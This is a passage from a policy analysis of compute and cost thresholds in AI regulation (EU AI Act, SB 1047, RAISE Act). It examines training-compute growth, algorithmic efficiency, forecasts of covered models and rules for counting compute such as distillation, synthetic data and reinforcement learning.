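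Regulators may also learn that they were too cautious. Heim and Koessler observe that governments regulate these models because they might be very risky. If evaluations keep showing that models of a given size are harmless, the threshold should go up, as the JRC study also advises.

Cheaper hardware is a more doubtful reason to raise a threshold. It lets more start-ups and universities afford a training run above the threshold, and raising it would spare them the paperwork. But 10^25 operations produce the same model whether they cost $10 million or $1 million. Heim and Koessler therefore say regulators who raise a threshold for this reason accept more risk. They suspect a misunderstanding in Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, which lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that may require a new threshold. The provision makes some sense if lawmakers were thinking about the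 number of companies covered. However, if more companies train such models, there are more chances for one of them to be careless, so cheaper hardware could equally be a reason to leave the threshold alone.

### Reasons to lower it

The case for lowering a threshold rests on the access effect. At the illustrative rate, a developer could match today's 10^26-operation models in three years with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations. Neither California's law nor New York's would cover the new model, even though it would have all the capabilities that worried legislators in the old ones.

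Capabilities spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier. This is only indirect evidence for a lower training threshold, since such a model may still have been expensive to train. But it suggests that governments may have only about a year to prepare for a capability before people can run models that have it at home.

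Even so, the threshold needn't fall as fast as efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency sets only the upper limit on how quickly it should fall, because the risk from a given capability also changes. Their point fits into the earlier formula. Suppose that defences improve each year, so that a model needs s times as much effective compute to pose the same risk. A threshold that holds risk constant is then:

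T × (s ÷ a)^t

If s is 1.5 and a is 2.83, a threshold of 10^25 should fall to about 1.5 × 10^24 after three years, not to 4.4 × 10^23, as it would if only efficiency mattered. If s equals a, the threshold should stay the same, and if defences improve faster than methods, it should rise. But s can be less than one. Heim and Koessler mention that malicious actors could become more numerous or capable, and the threshold would then have to fall faster than efficiency alone implies. Their upper limit therefore holds only if society isn't becoming more vulnerable. Nobody has a good estimate of s, so regulators can use the formula to see what they disagree about, but not to set a number.

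A lower threshold also covers old models that were never dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered Falcon 180B and missed Llama-3 8B, a newer and better model that took less compute. A threshold low enough to cover Llama-3 8B would cover Falcon 180B as well. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators might need to add a condition based on when a model was developed, though they warn that this would complicate the rules considerably. Regulators could, for example, apply each year's threshold only to models whose training starts that year.

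Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, but they allow that it might have to come down if efficiency gains began to outpace the growth of training runs. That exception seems to compare the wrong things, because the comparison doesn't settle the direction under either aim a legislator might choose. A threshold meant to hold capability constant has to fall whenever methods improve, even if training runs are growing much faster. A threshold meant to follow the largest runs falls only if those runs shrink, which would require the leading developers to save compute when they find better methods. Erben and colleagues note that the industry has so far put its efficiency gains into larger models instead.

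Their reluctance to lower the threshold suits the EU better than California or New York. The European Commission can bring a dangerous model back under the rules if it falls below a raised threshold. No official in California or New York could do this if those states raised their thresholds to follow the frontier.

A law could instead have two compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes one such proposal, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. Developers of models above the lower threshold would have had to register them in advance and run benchmark tests, while those with models above the higher one would have needed a safety plan and a permit. The higher threshold could rise with the largest training runs while the lower one stayed the same or fell, which is easier to defend than trying to make a single threshold rise and fall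 at the same time. This would work only if the duties at the lower level were light, since they could eventually apply to hundreds of models.

Some dangerous models would fall below any plausible general threshold. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. If lawmakers are worried about specialised biological models, they need a separate rule for them.

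### How a cost threshold drifts

A cost threshold rises in compute terms as computation gets cheaper, even if nobody amends it. If computation gets 30% cheaper each year, a dollar buys about 1.43 times as many operations as it did the year before (1 ÷ 0.7). After three years, a $100 million threshold that began at the equivalent of 10^26 operations would have risen to about 2.9 × 10^26. If the threshold were also adjusted for consumer prices, as in SB 1047, and inflation were 3% a year, it would be about 3.2 × 10^26.

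This helps a law that is meant to follow the frontier, but only a little. At the illustrative rates, the largest training run after three years would use 91 times as much compute and cost about 31 times as much, so a $100 million threshold would still cover more models every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year, slightly faster than in this example.

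For a law meant to hold capability constant, the drift makes a fixed dollar threshold worse than a fixed compute threshold. After three years, a developer spending just under $100 million gets 2.9 times as many operations, and better methods make each operation about 23 times as effective, for a combined gain of about 66-fold. A developer just under a fixed compute threshold would gain only the 23-fold improvement from better methods.

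A 30% annual fall in prices is close to the recent rate. Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which makes a given amount of performance about a third cheaper each year. But the growth was uneven, as performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips.

Rental prices, which SB 1047 would have used, can even rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 40% of the chip's top speed, $100 million would have bought about 8.5 × 10^25 operations in October but only 6.1 × 10^25 in March. The amount of H100 computing needed to reach the threshold fell by more than a quarter in five months. An average price that included newer chips might have changed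 less.

### Joining cost and compute

Some laws combine a cost test with a compute test. The effective threshold is the higher of the two if a model must exceed both, and the lower if exceeding either is enough. The table uses a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a cost threshold of $100 million, which are equal when 10^18 operations cost one dollar.

| Price of 10^18 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Effective threshold with "and" | Effective threshold with "or" |
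|---|---|---|---|
| $1.40 | 7.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 (compute) | 7.1 × 10^25 (cost) |
| $1.00 | 10^26 | 10^26 (both) | 10^26 (both) |
| $0.34, after three years of 30% falls | 2.9 × 10^26 | 2.9 × 10^26 (cost) | 10^26 (compute) |

If a law covers only models that meet both a compute test and a cost test, then as computing prices fall, the cost test increasingly determines which models are covered, and the law covers fewer models than the compute test alone would. If meeting either test is enough, the cost test matters only when computation is expensive.

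SB 1047 at first covered models that met either a compute test or a performance test, rather than a compute or cost test. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, describes a bill that covered any model above 10^26 operations or with similar expected performance on common benchmarks. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the point of comparison as the performance that 10^26 operations would have achieved in 2024.

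The words "in 2024" would have held the bill's capability standard constant, so a model that needed only 4.4 × 10^24 operations to match the 2024 standard would have been covered three years later. Without the date, developers would have compared their models with whatever 10^26 operations could achieve at the time, a standard that rises as methods improve. The committee noted that the bill's author had agreed to delete "in 2024", which earlier amendments should already have removed.

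The legislature later dropped the performance test and required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, a change that Mowshowitz thought severely weakened the bill. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the cost test was meant to exclude models from small companies. The main advantage of requiring both tests is that the cost test would have kept excluding those models as computation got cheaper.

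But the cost threshold might have mattered from the start. Fenwick reports Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate that a 10^26-operation model would cost $70 million to $100 million to train. At the low end of that range, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold by about 40% without reaching the cost threshold.

The "and" would also have limited what officials could change later. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have let California's Government Operations Agency set a new compute number from 2027. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*. It could have narrowed the law by raising the compute number, but it would have had little power to widen it. If it had cut the number to 10^25 because dangerous models had become cheap to train,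 a new model that cost $50 million would still have been outside the law.

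## How fast training scale and efficiency are changing

How far a threshold needs to move depends mainly on how fast the largest training runs grow and how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Researchers have measured the growth in training runs much better than the fall in required compute. But since mid-2025 even that growth has been hard to check, because the leading companies publish so little about their training.

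### Growth since 2020

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Its trend for the top five models rose about 10,000-fold over that period. Erben and colleagues had assumed four- to five-fold annual growth, based on notable models from 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gave 4.4-fold annual growth for notable models since 2010. These estimates are similar even though they cover different models and years, which gives some confidence in the long-run trend.

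Six-year averages are much less informative about the past year than about the long-run trend. Suppose training compute had grown 5.5-fold a year for five years and then only doubled in the sixth. The total increase would still be about 10,000-fold, and the average would still be 4.6-fold a year. A regulator who reviews a threshold every six months needs the latest year's growth rate, because a six-year average can hide a sharp slowdown.

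There is reason to expect growth in training scale to slow, because training runs are approaching a practical limit on their length. Training runs have grown because developers used more chips, used better chips and ran them for longer. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in scale since 2018. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer who waited could start later with better chips and methods. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027, with a likely range of 2025 to 2029.

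If training runs stopped getting 1.4 times longer each year, fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold. If longer runs instead account for a third of the growth on a logarithmic scale, it would slow to about 2.9-fold. Developers could make up the difference by buying chips faster.

In May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (2026) gave a far higher growth rate of about 44-fold a year since 2023, which it attributed to Epoch AI without a working link to the source. Three years at that rate would multiply compute by about 85,000, taking it from GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to 1.8 × 10^30, thousands of times more than any known run. The number may be a garbled version of 4.4, but regulators should ignore it either way.

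### The largest runs since 2025

The largest publicly known training run has barely grown since February 2025, when xAI released Grok-3. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 and is still the largest known run on Epoch AI's list. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold per year since then, it would now be about 5 × 10^27 operations.

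For a while, the shortage of chips was a good explanation for the absence of training runs of 10^27 operations. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in late 2025 that OpenAI had started the year with around 500,000 chips. A run of that size would have occupied about half of those chips for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Josh You didn't expect such a run until 2027.

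Chips are now less of an obstacle to large training runs. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's successor, SpaceXAI, has a data centre in Memphis with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of top speed, the data centre could perform 10^27 operations in about 19 days.

Money isn't much of an obstacle to a single training run either. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At the H100 rental price that SemiAnalysis reported for March 2026, 10^26 operations would cost about $164 million, or around 0.4% of a year's spending at Anthropic's current rate. Yet most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that to train. The company could presumably afford a much larger run, so it must have found better uses for most of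 its compute, such as experiments and serving customers.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) dates this disclosure by co-founder Sam McCandlish to 4 December. McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude takes, and that some models used far less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure includes post-training. These models therefore seem to be below the threshold in California and New York, where the law also counts post-training.

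The disclosure doesn't cover every model, and Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, may still exceed 10^26. He guesses that the first version of Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26, and that a run Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 might use 1.5 × 10^27. These are one forum commenter's guesses, but even the larger is well below the fivefold trend.

Chip sales also point to slower growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If the largest training run used a constant share of those chips and got 1.4 times longer each year, its compute would grow 3.5-fold a year. For its compute to grow fivefold a year, the run would have to use a larger share of the chips every year.

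The rate assumed in 2025 has therefore held as an average since 2020, but no public evidence shows that it has held since mid-2025. Someone may have finished a much larger run in secret, though the available evidence mostly suggests a slowdown.

### What the largest runs cost

Estimates of cost growth have changed more than estimates of compute growth. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that spending on large training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, with the cost of a chip cluster spread over the time it spends training. By November 2026, its estimate was 3.5-fold a year.

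The newer figure for spending growth fits better with the other trends. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance, compute should grow about 5.2-fold, close to the measured fivefold. If spending grows 2.4-fold, compute would grow only about 3.6-fold. This check is rough because Epoch AI measured chip prices only from 2023.

The choice of growth rate matters a lot for a law with a cost threshold. Over three years, the cost of the largest run would grow about 14-fold at the older rate and 43-fold at the newer one. If a legislator used the 2025 figure to adjust a $100 million threshold, it would reach $1.4 billion after three years, but it would need to reach $4.3 billion to keep pace with costs growing at the newer rate. The legislator might accept the lower threshold because it would cover more models, but the formula was meant to keep pace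 with costs.

### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The usual baseline for efficiency is *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 that measure how well language models predict text in two standard collections, WikiText and Penn Treebank. They fitted an equation that relates a model's error to its size, its training data and its date. If a later model has a lower error than an earlier one with the same size and data, they attribute the difference to better methods.

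"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given level of error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. In May 2025, Epoch AI gave the same 1.8 to 5.3 as the range of existing estimates, so that range may mostly reflect the uncertainty in this one study rather than differences between studies.

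The measure also has limits for a regulator, because it misses most of the gains from post-training and its data end in 2023, before reasoning models. *The Closing Window* gives a wider range of estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, which shows how little agreement there is.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of these efficiency gains. They started from an estimate, based on Ho and colleagues' work, that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with and without some of the period's main inventions. The inventions they tested explained less than a 10-fold gain, and others that they estimated from published research explained less than another 10-fold, which left a gain of more than 200-fold unexplained.

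Most of the missing gain depended on scale. The biggest contribution came from replacing LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. A small transformer has only a modest advantage over an LSTM trained with the same compute, but the advantage grows as both get larger. After including this effect, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold.

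A little algebra shows why scale can matter so much. Suppose error falls as a power of training compute, and the new method's exponent is r times the old one's. If the two methods perform equally at compute C₀, then at compute C the new method is more efficient by a factor of:

G = (C ÷ C₀)^(r − 1)

With an illustrative r of 1.2, the new method is about 4 times more efficient at 1,000 times C₀ and about 16 times more efficient at a million times C₀. A researcher who tested it only near C₀ would find almost no gain. If r is exactly 1, the advantage is the same at every scale, as most estimates of a single yearly rate assume.

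A rate like 2.8-fold a year is an average over a period in which one design change produced much of the efficiency gain, so it doesn't predict the next three years well. It may also overstate progress for small developers. Lowering a threshold 2.8-fold a year to hold capability constant assumes that a developer training with 10^23 operations gains as much from new methods as one training with 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that, at least in the past, the smaller developer gained less, so the threshold could fall more slowly.

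There are strong claims about 2026 but no comparable measurement. McCandlish attributes many recent improvements in AI to better algorithms, according to IT之家, and expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. Nesov guesses that methods that became available in 2026 were worth about a threefold increase in compute, which would be close to the historical average for one year. But if AI systems speed up research on algorithms, any rate estimated from the years before 2024 will be too low.

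### Why nobody tests efficiency at full size

The obvious way to measure gains in training efficiency would be to train two frontier models, one with old methods and one with new, and compare them. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 10^26 operations and believes its new methods are three times as efficient as last year's. To check, it would have to train a second model with last year's methods and 3 × 10^26 operations, then see whether the two perform equally well.

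At the March 2026 rental price, the second run would cost about $490 million. If the developer was right, it would end up with a model no better than the one it already had. It would learn the combined effect of its new methods but not which of them worked. To separate the effects of five changes by removing one at a time, it would need five more large runs.

Companies test their methods on much smaller models. Transformer reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, described such experiments as essential before a company commits to a large and expensive run. Developers can repeat an experiment at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend to larger models. This usually works well enough to choose between methods, which is all a company needs. It is less reliable for estimating the size of the gain at the frontier, because a small error in r grows with every tenfold increase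 in scale.

A public regulator that funded its own tests would have to run them at even smaller scales. It would probably learn more by asking developers for their existing results, although companies consider their training methods among their most valuable secrets.

### Why the 13-fold price fall is a different number

A much faster rate has had more attention. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The finding, which Epoch AI published in September, covers five tests in mathematics, science and games of skill. This rate measures the price of using a model, not of training one, so it would be a mistake to put it into a formula for a training threshold.

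Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 a new OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, so the fall in this example is much faster than the average. Other estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study that found prices falling by 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics contest.

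Even a perfect estimate of the price of use would be the wrong rate for training. Ignoring the developer's profit margin, the cost of answering a question is roughly:

Cost ≈ 2 × N × (tokens written) × (price per operation)

N is again the number of active parameters. The cost falls if chips get cheaper, the model reaches its answer in fewer words or the developer makes the model smaller. Companies can also cut their margins or keep their chips busier. None of this requires less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so the same computing capacity could do nearly 1.8 times as much of this work.

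The formula doesn't include the amount of training data, D. A developer can therefore make a model cheaper to use by training a smaller one on more data, though this may take more training compute. The figures below, for two models that perform equally well, are invented but realistic enough to show how this works.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 200 billion | 50 billion |
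| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 60 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Operations to write 1,000 tokens | 4 × 10^14 | 10^14 |

The smaller model costs a quarter as much to use but took 50% more compute to train. A price index would show a fourfold improvement even though a regulator measuring training efficiency would find a decline. Distillation has a similar effect, since a model that is cheap to use may depend on an expensive teacher model.

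A regulator who confused the two rates could set the threshold far too low. Dividing the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations by 13 every year would reduce it to about 4.6 × 10^21 in three years. Dividing it by 2.8 every year would leave it at about 4.4 × 10^23, nearly 100 times higher. The price of use matters for other parts of AI policy, because it determines how many people can afford a capability once a model has it.

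### Counting the models above a threshold

In April 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) reported that Epoch AI's database contained 12 models above 10^25 operations. Within two weeks, the same outlet put the number at more than 30. It said new releases or a change of method might explain the difference.

Epoch AI had counted over 30 such models by June 2025, so the figure of 12 was wrong when it appeared. The mistake may have happened because the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from 12 developers. A compliance officer who read only the first report would have thought the systemic-risk class was less than half its actual size.

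The count of 33 is uncertain. Epoch AI labels only nine of the estimates "high-precision". Of the 25 models with a numerical estimate, 12 are between 1 × 10^25 and 2.2 × 10^25. Many of these could actually be below the threshold if their estimates are off by as much as Epoch AI's estimates from test scores typically are. Another 22 models not included in the count might be above the threshold. The true count for mid-2025 could be as low as about 20 if all the doubtful models are below the threshold, or as high as 55 if they are all above it.

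Epoch AI considers "confident" records in its wider database accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10 and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. If a speculative estimate is 10^26, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 3 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold, to 3 × 10^27, which is far above the American one.

The list also stops in mid-2025, and Epoch AI hasn't published a later count. During 2024, developers announced about two models a month trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Even if that pace had not increased, the total would have been roughly 60 in August 2026 and would be nearly 70 now.

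| Threshold | Forecast | Latest count from Epoch AI (mid-2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | Erben and colleagues: 25 to 2,007, at dates from August 2025 to August 2026 | 33, with 22 more possible |
| 10^25 | Kumar and Manning: 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 | Same |
| 10^26 | Epoch AI: about 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80 | 2, with 8 lacking an estimate |
| 10^26 | Kumar and Manning: 45 to 148 by the end of 2028 | Same |
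| One tenth of the largest run | Kumar and Manning: 14 to 16 a year, 2025 to 2028 | 6, with 8 lacking an estimate |

The JRC forecast is too wide to be useful. Its lower end was already below Epoch AI's count before the first forecast date, and its upper end is more than 30 times the rough figure of 60 for August 2026. A regulator couldn't use it to decide even roughly how many evaluators to hire.

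Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 looks more plausible. The total was about 30 in April 2025. If developers added two models a month from then on, it would reach 118 by the end of 2028, near the bottom of the forecast's 90% range of 103 to 306. Reaching their median forecast of 165 would require an average of about three a month.

Forecasts for 10^26 depend much more on the growth of the very largest runs. For its projection, Epoch AI first estimated the compute of the largest run in each future year from the money invested, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they had been since 2010, drew models at random from that distribution and counted how many exceeded the threshold.

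In Epoch AI's median scenario, compute grows 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when a single training cluster would cost $200 billion. Epoch AI first estimated $300 billion but lowered the figure after calculating how much electricity all the projected models would need. The choice of which past years to extrapolate from can also change the projected number of models by up to a factor of two.

Two of the assumptions now look doubtful. If the largest runs have grown more slowly than 4.6-fold since mid-2025, fewer models will have crossed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's low-confidence estimate that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 operations may well be too high if most of the later models covered by McCandlish's disclosure took less than 10^26. Only one of the 33 models, Grok-3, would then have an estimate above the American threshold.

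The number of notable models released in 2025 was close to Epoch AI's projection, which assumed growth of 18% a year. Its trend line implied 88 notable models worldwide that year, and the United States, China and South Korea produced 85 between them, even though Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that releases fell in every major region. The 2025 count may also rise, because researchers usually add more models to the database later.

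Relative thresholds are easier to forecast, but perhaps not by as much as Kumar and Manning's narrow range of 14 to 16 models suggests. Epoch AI expects 11 notable models a year to be within a factor of ten of the largest training run by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. The low figure would result if only one or two companies kept investing at the highest level. A relative threshold adjusts for growth in compute, but the number of models it captures still depends on how many companies compete at the top.

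### Uncertainties that could change a decision

Uncertainty about these rates matters more when reviews are further apart. The table shows the total change over six months and over three years at the low and high ends of the published ranges.

| Rate | Published range, per year | Over six months | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of training compute | 4- to 6-fold | 2.0- to 2.4-fold | 64- to 216-fold |
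| Growth of training cost | 2.4- to 3.5-fold | 1.5- to 1.9-fold | 14- to 43-fold |
| Fall in compute for a given error | 1.8- to 5.3-fold | 1.3- to 2.3-fold | 6- to 149-fold |

A regulator who reviews the threshold every six months could use either end of any range and be wrong by a factor of at most 1.7, slightly more than the typical 1.4-fold difference between the two ways of counting a model's compute. Over three years, the efficiency range alone allows a 25-fold error, so a legislature that wanted to hold capability constant wouldn't know whether to lower a threshold of 10^25 to 1.7 × 10^24 or to 6.7 × 10^22.

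The largest training run so far could be close to Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP or ten times larger, and more frequent reviews can't resolve that uncertainty. If the threshold were set at one-tenth of the largest run, it could be about 5 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and several leading models could fall between those two values.

The number of models above 10^26 matters even more, because it could change whether the threshold should go up or down. A regulator that wants to cover 10 to 20 models should raise the threshold if 30 have crossed 10^26, as Epoch AI projected for the start of 2027, but lower it if only five have because of slower growth and more efficient training. Both are possible on the public evidence.

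Anthropic has concluded that 10^26 is too high. IT之家 reports that since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said this would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for requesting a rule that would cover more of its own models, though it could also benefit if its competitors had to comply. It can't see how much compute its competitors use, so its advice is good evidence about its own models but much weaker evidence about the industry.

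The European Commission can replace some of this guesswork with the notifications it receives, but officials in California and New York can't. If efficient training keeps the best models under 10^26, those officials will have no filings from which to count them.

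## Changing the rules for counting compute and cost

A company has to file only if its model's total compute or cost is above the threshold, and that total depends on which activities count. A regulator can therefore widen or narrow a law's scope by changing the accounting standard, without changing the threshold.

The choice of which compute to count mattered less when lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Counting or excluding the rest could rarely move a model across the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data, reasoning training and reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. All of these can use a lot of compute, and regulations often don't count it.

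### Who has written counting rules

AI companies published the first set of counting rules in the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of 2024. Casper and colleagues knew of no other public guidelines when they wrote, and they point out that the Forum represents industry interests. The European Commission published the official rules in July 2025, in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Erben and colleagues proposed another set in their study for the JRC.

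In their first six principles, Casper and colleagues ask for standards that leave companies few ways to game the total, don't discourage them from reducing risks, and work the same way across companies and countries. These aims are useful for checking the other three sets, which differ most on synthetic data and on models built from other models.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
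|---|---|---|---|
| Training a teacher model | Not addressed | Excluded | Excluded |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | Included, with rejected samples, unless the data are public | Excluded if other models could reuse the data |
| Reinforcement learning | Not addressed separately | Included, except for training reward models | Included |
| Discarded runs | Excluded | Excluded if only people learned from them | Excluded |
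| Safety work | Not addressed | Testing excluded, safety training included | No exemption for safety training |
| Existing models combined into one | All their compute, if trained further together | All their compute | Sometimes only the largest model's compute |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Every operation counts equally | Every operation counts equally | Every operation counts equally |

### Teachers and synthetic data

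Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. A larger model, the teacher, generated text for part of the training data, using another 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company had already trained the teacher with 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | What counts | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, if items it doesn't address are left out | Own training | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | Own training, since other models could reuse the text | 6 × 10^24 | No |
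| European Commission, text kept private | Own training and generation | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| European Commission, text made public | Own training | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Teacher divided equally among 20 students | Own training, generation and a twentieth of the teacher | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Teacher counted in full | Everything | 4.9 × 10^25 | Yes |

All three published rule sets leave this model below the threshold. Under the Commission's rules it falls short by 10^24 FLOP, so a regulator who attributed slightly more than one fortieth of the teacher's compute to the student would move it into the systemic-risk class.

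One reason to count the teacher is to prevent gaming. Otherwise a company could train one very large model, never release it, and sell only students that stay under the threshold. EU law may already cover such a teacher, because the European Commission treats a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product. But the Commission doesn't say whether distillation is such a process.

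Counting all of the teacher's compute would create a worse problem, though. A tiny student trained with 10^22 operations would be assigned the teacher's full 4 × 10^25 and fall into the systemic-risk class, even if it could do very little. A developer may also not know how much compute a rival used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training data set whose makers used 17 models, many of them closed, with undisclosed compute. They also see no reliable way to work out how much of a student's ability comes from the teacher's compute.

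A separate rule for distilled models, like the one in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, would work better than counting the teacher model toward the distilled model's total.

Under the Commission's rules, whether a student counts as a new model also depends on how it begins. Anything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run counts as part of that model, so a student made by shrinking the teacher and training it further probably counts as the same model as the teacher. A student with its own pre-training run, as in the example, is a new model with a new total.

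The European Commission excludes the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. That is sensible for text a company finds online, but the rule apparently also lets a company lower its total by publishing data it generated itself. A company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 3 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data could cut its total from 1.1 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the 10^25 threshold. Few companies would give away valuable data for this, but some might if they were just over the threshold.

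Erben and colleagues would leave out all reusable synthetic data because, they argue, it resembles human-written data, keeps its value for other models and is hard for an auditor to identify. They acknowledge that the AI Act suggests otherwise, since recital 111, in its explanatory introduction, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. The Commission even includes rejected samples, so a company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

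### Reinforcement learning, safety training and failed runs

A model learning by reinforcement uses compute both to make attempts and to learn from them, and the attempts can take far more. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that counted only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the total.

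Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, because they depend on what the model can do at the time and would be of little use for training another model. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which presumably includes the attempts. The Forum's brief has no separate rule for them, which was less of a problem in 2024 than it is now.

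However, Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks about them. If developers could also leave those techniques out of the total, they could report about 9.7 × 10^24 for a model that actually used 1.2 × 10^25, 19% of it for reinforcement learning. The allowance is therefore too generous for reinforcement learning, which can greatly change a model's abilities.

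People disagree more about whether to count compute used for safety work. The European Commission excludes evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) because they don't improve the model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests counts because it changes the model's parameters. A company at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP might skip some safety training to stay under the threshold, the kind of incentive Casper and colleagues want to avoid.

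Exempting safety training would remove that incentive, but a company could then label much of its ordinary fine-tuning as safety work. Erben and colleagues advise against judging techniques by their purpose, because safety training often makes a model more capable and nobody can cleanly separate its effects on safety and capability.

The amounts of compute involved suggest that Erben and colleagues are right, at least for now. They estimate that one round of training on people's preferences for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's compute. They estimate that another stage of fine-tuning, for Llama itself, used about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. Counting safety work can therefore change the outcome only for models very close to the threshold, but a loosely worded exemption could cover much more than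 safety work.

Failed experiments cause far less dispute. The Frontier Model Forum leaves out discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. The Commission leaves out research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. These exclusions may be large, since leading companies use much of their compute for experiments. But a rule that counted experiments would have to divide their compute among all the later models that benefited.

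### Low-precision arithmetic

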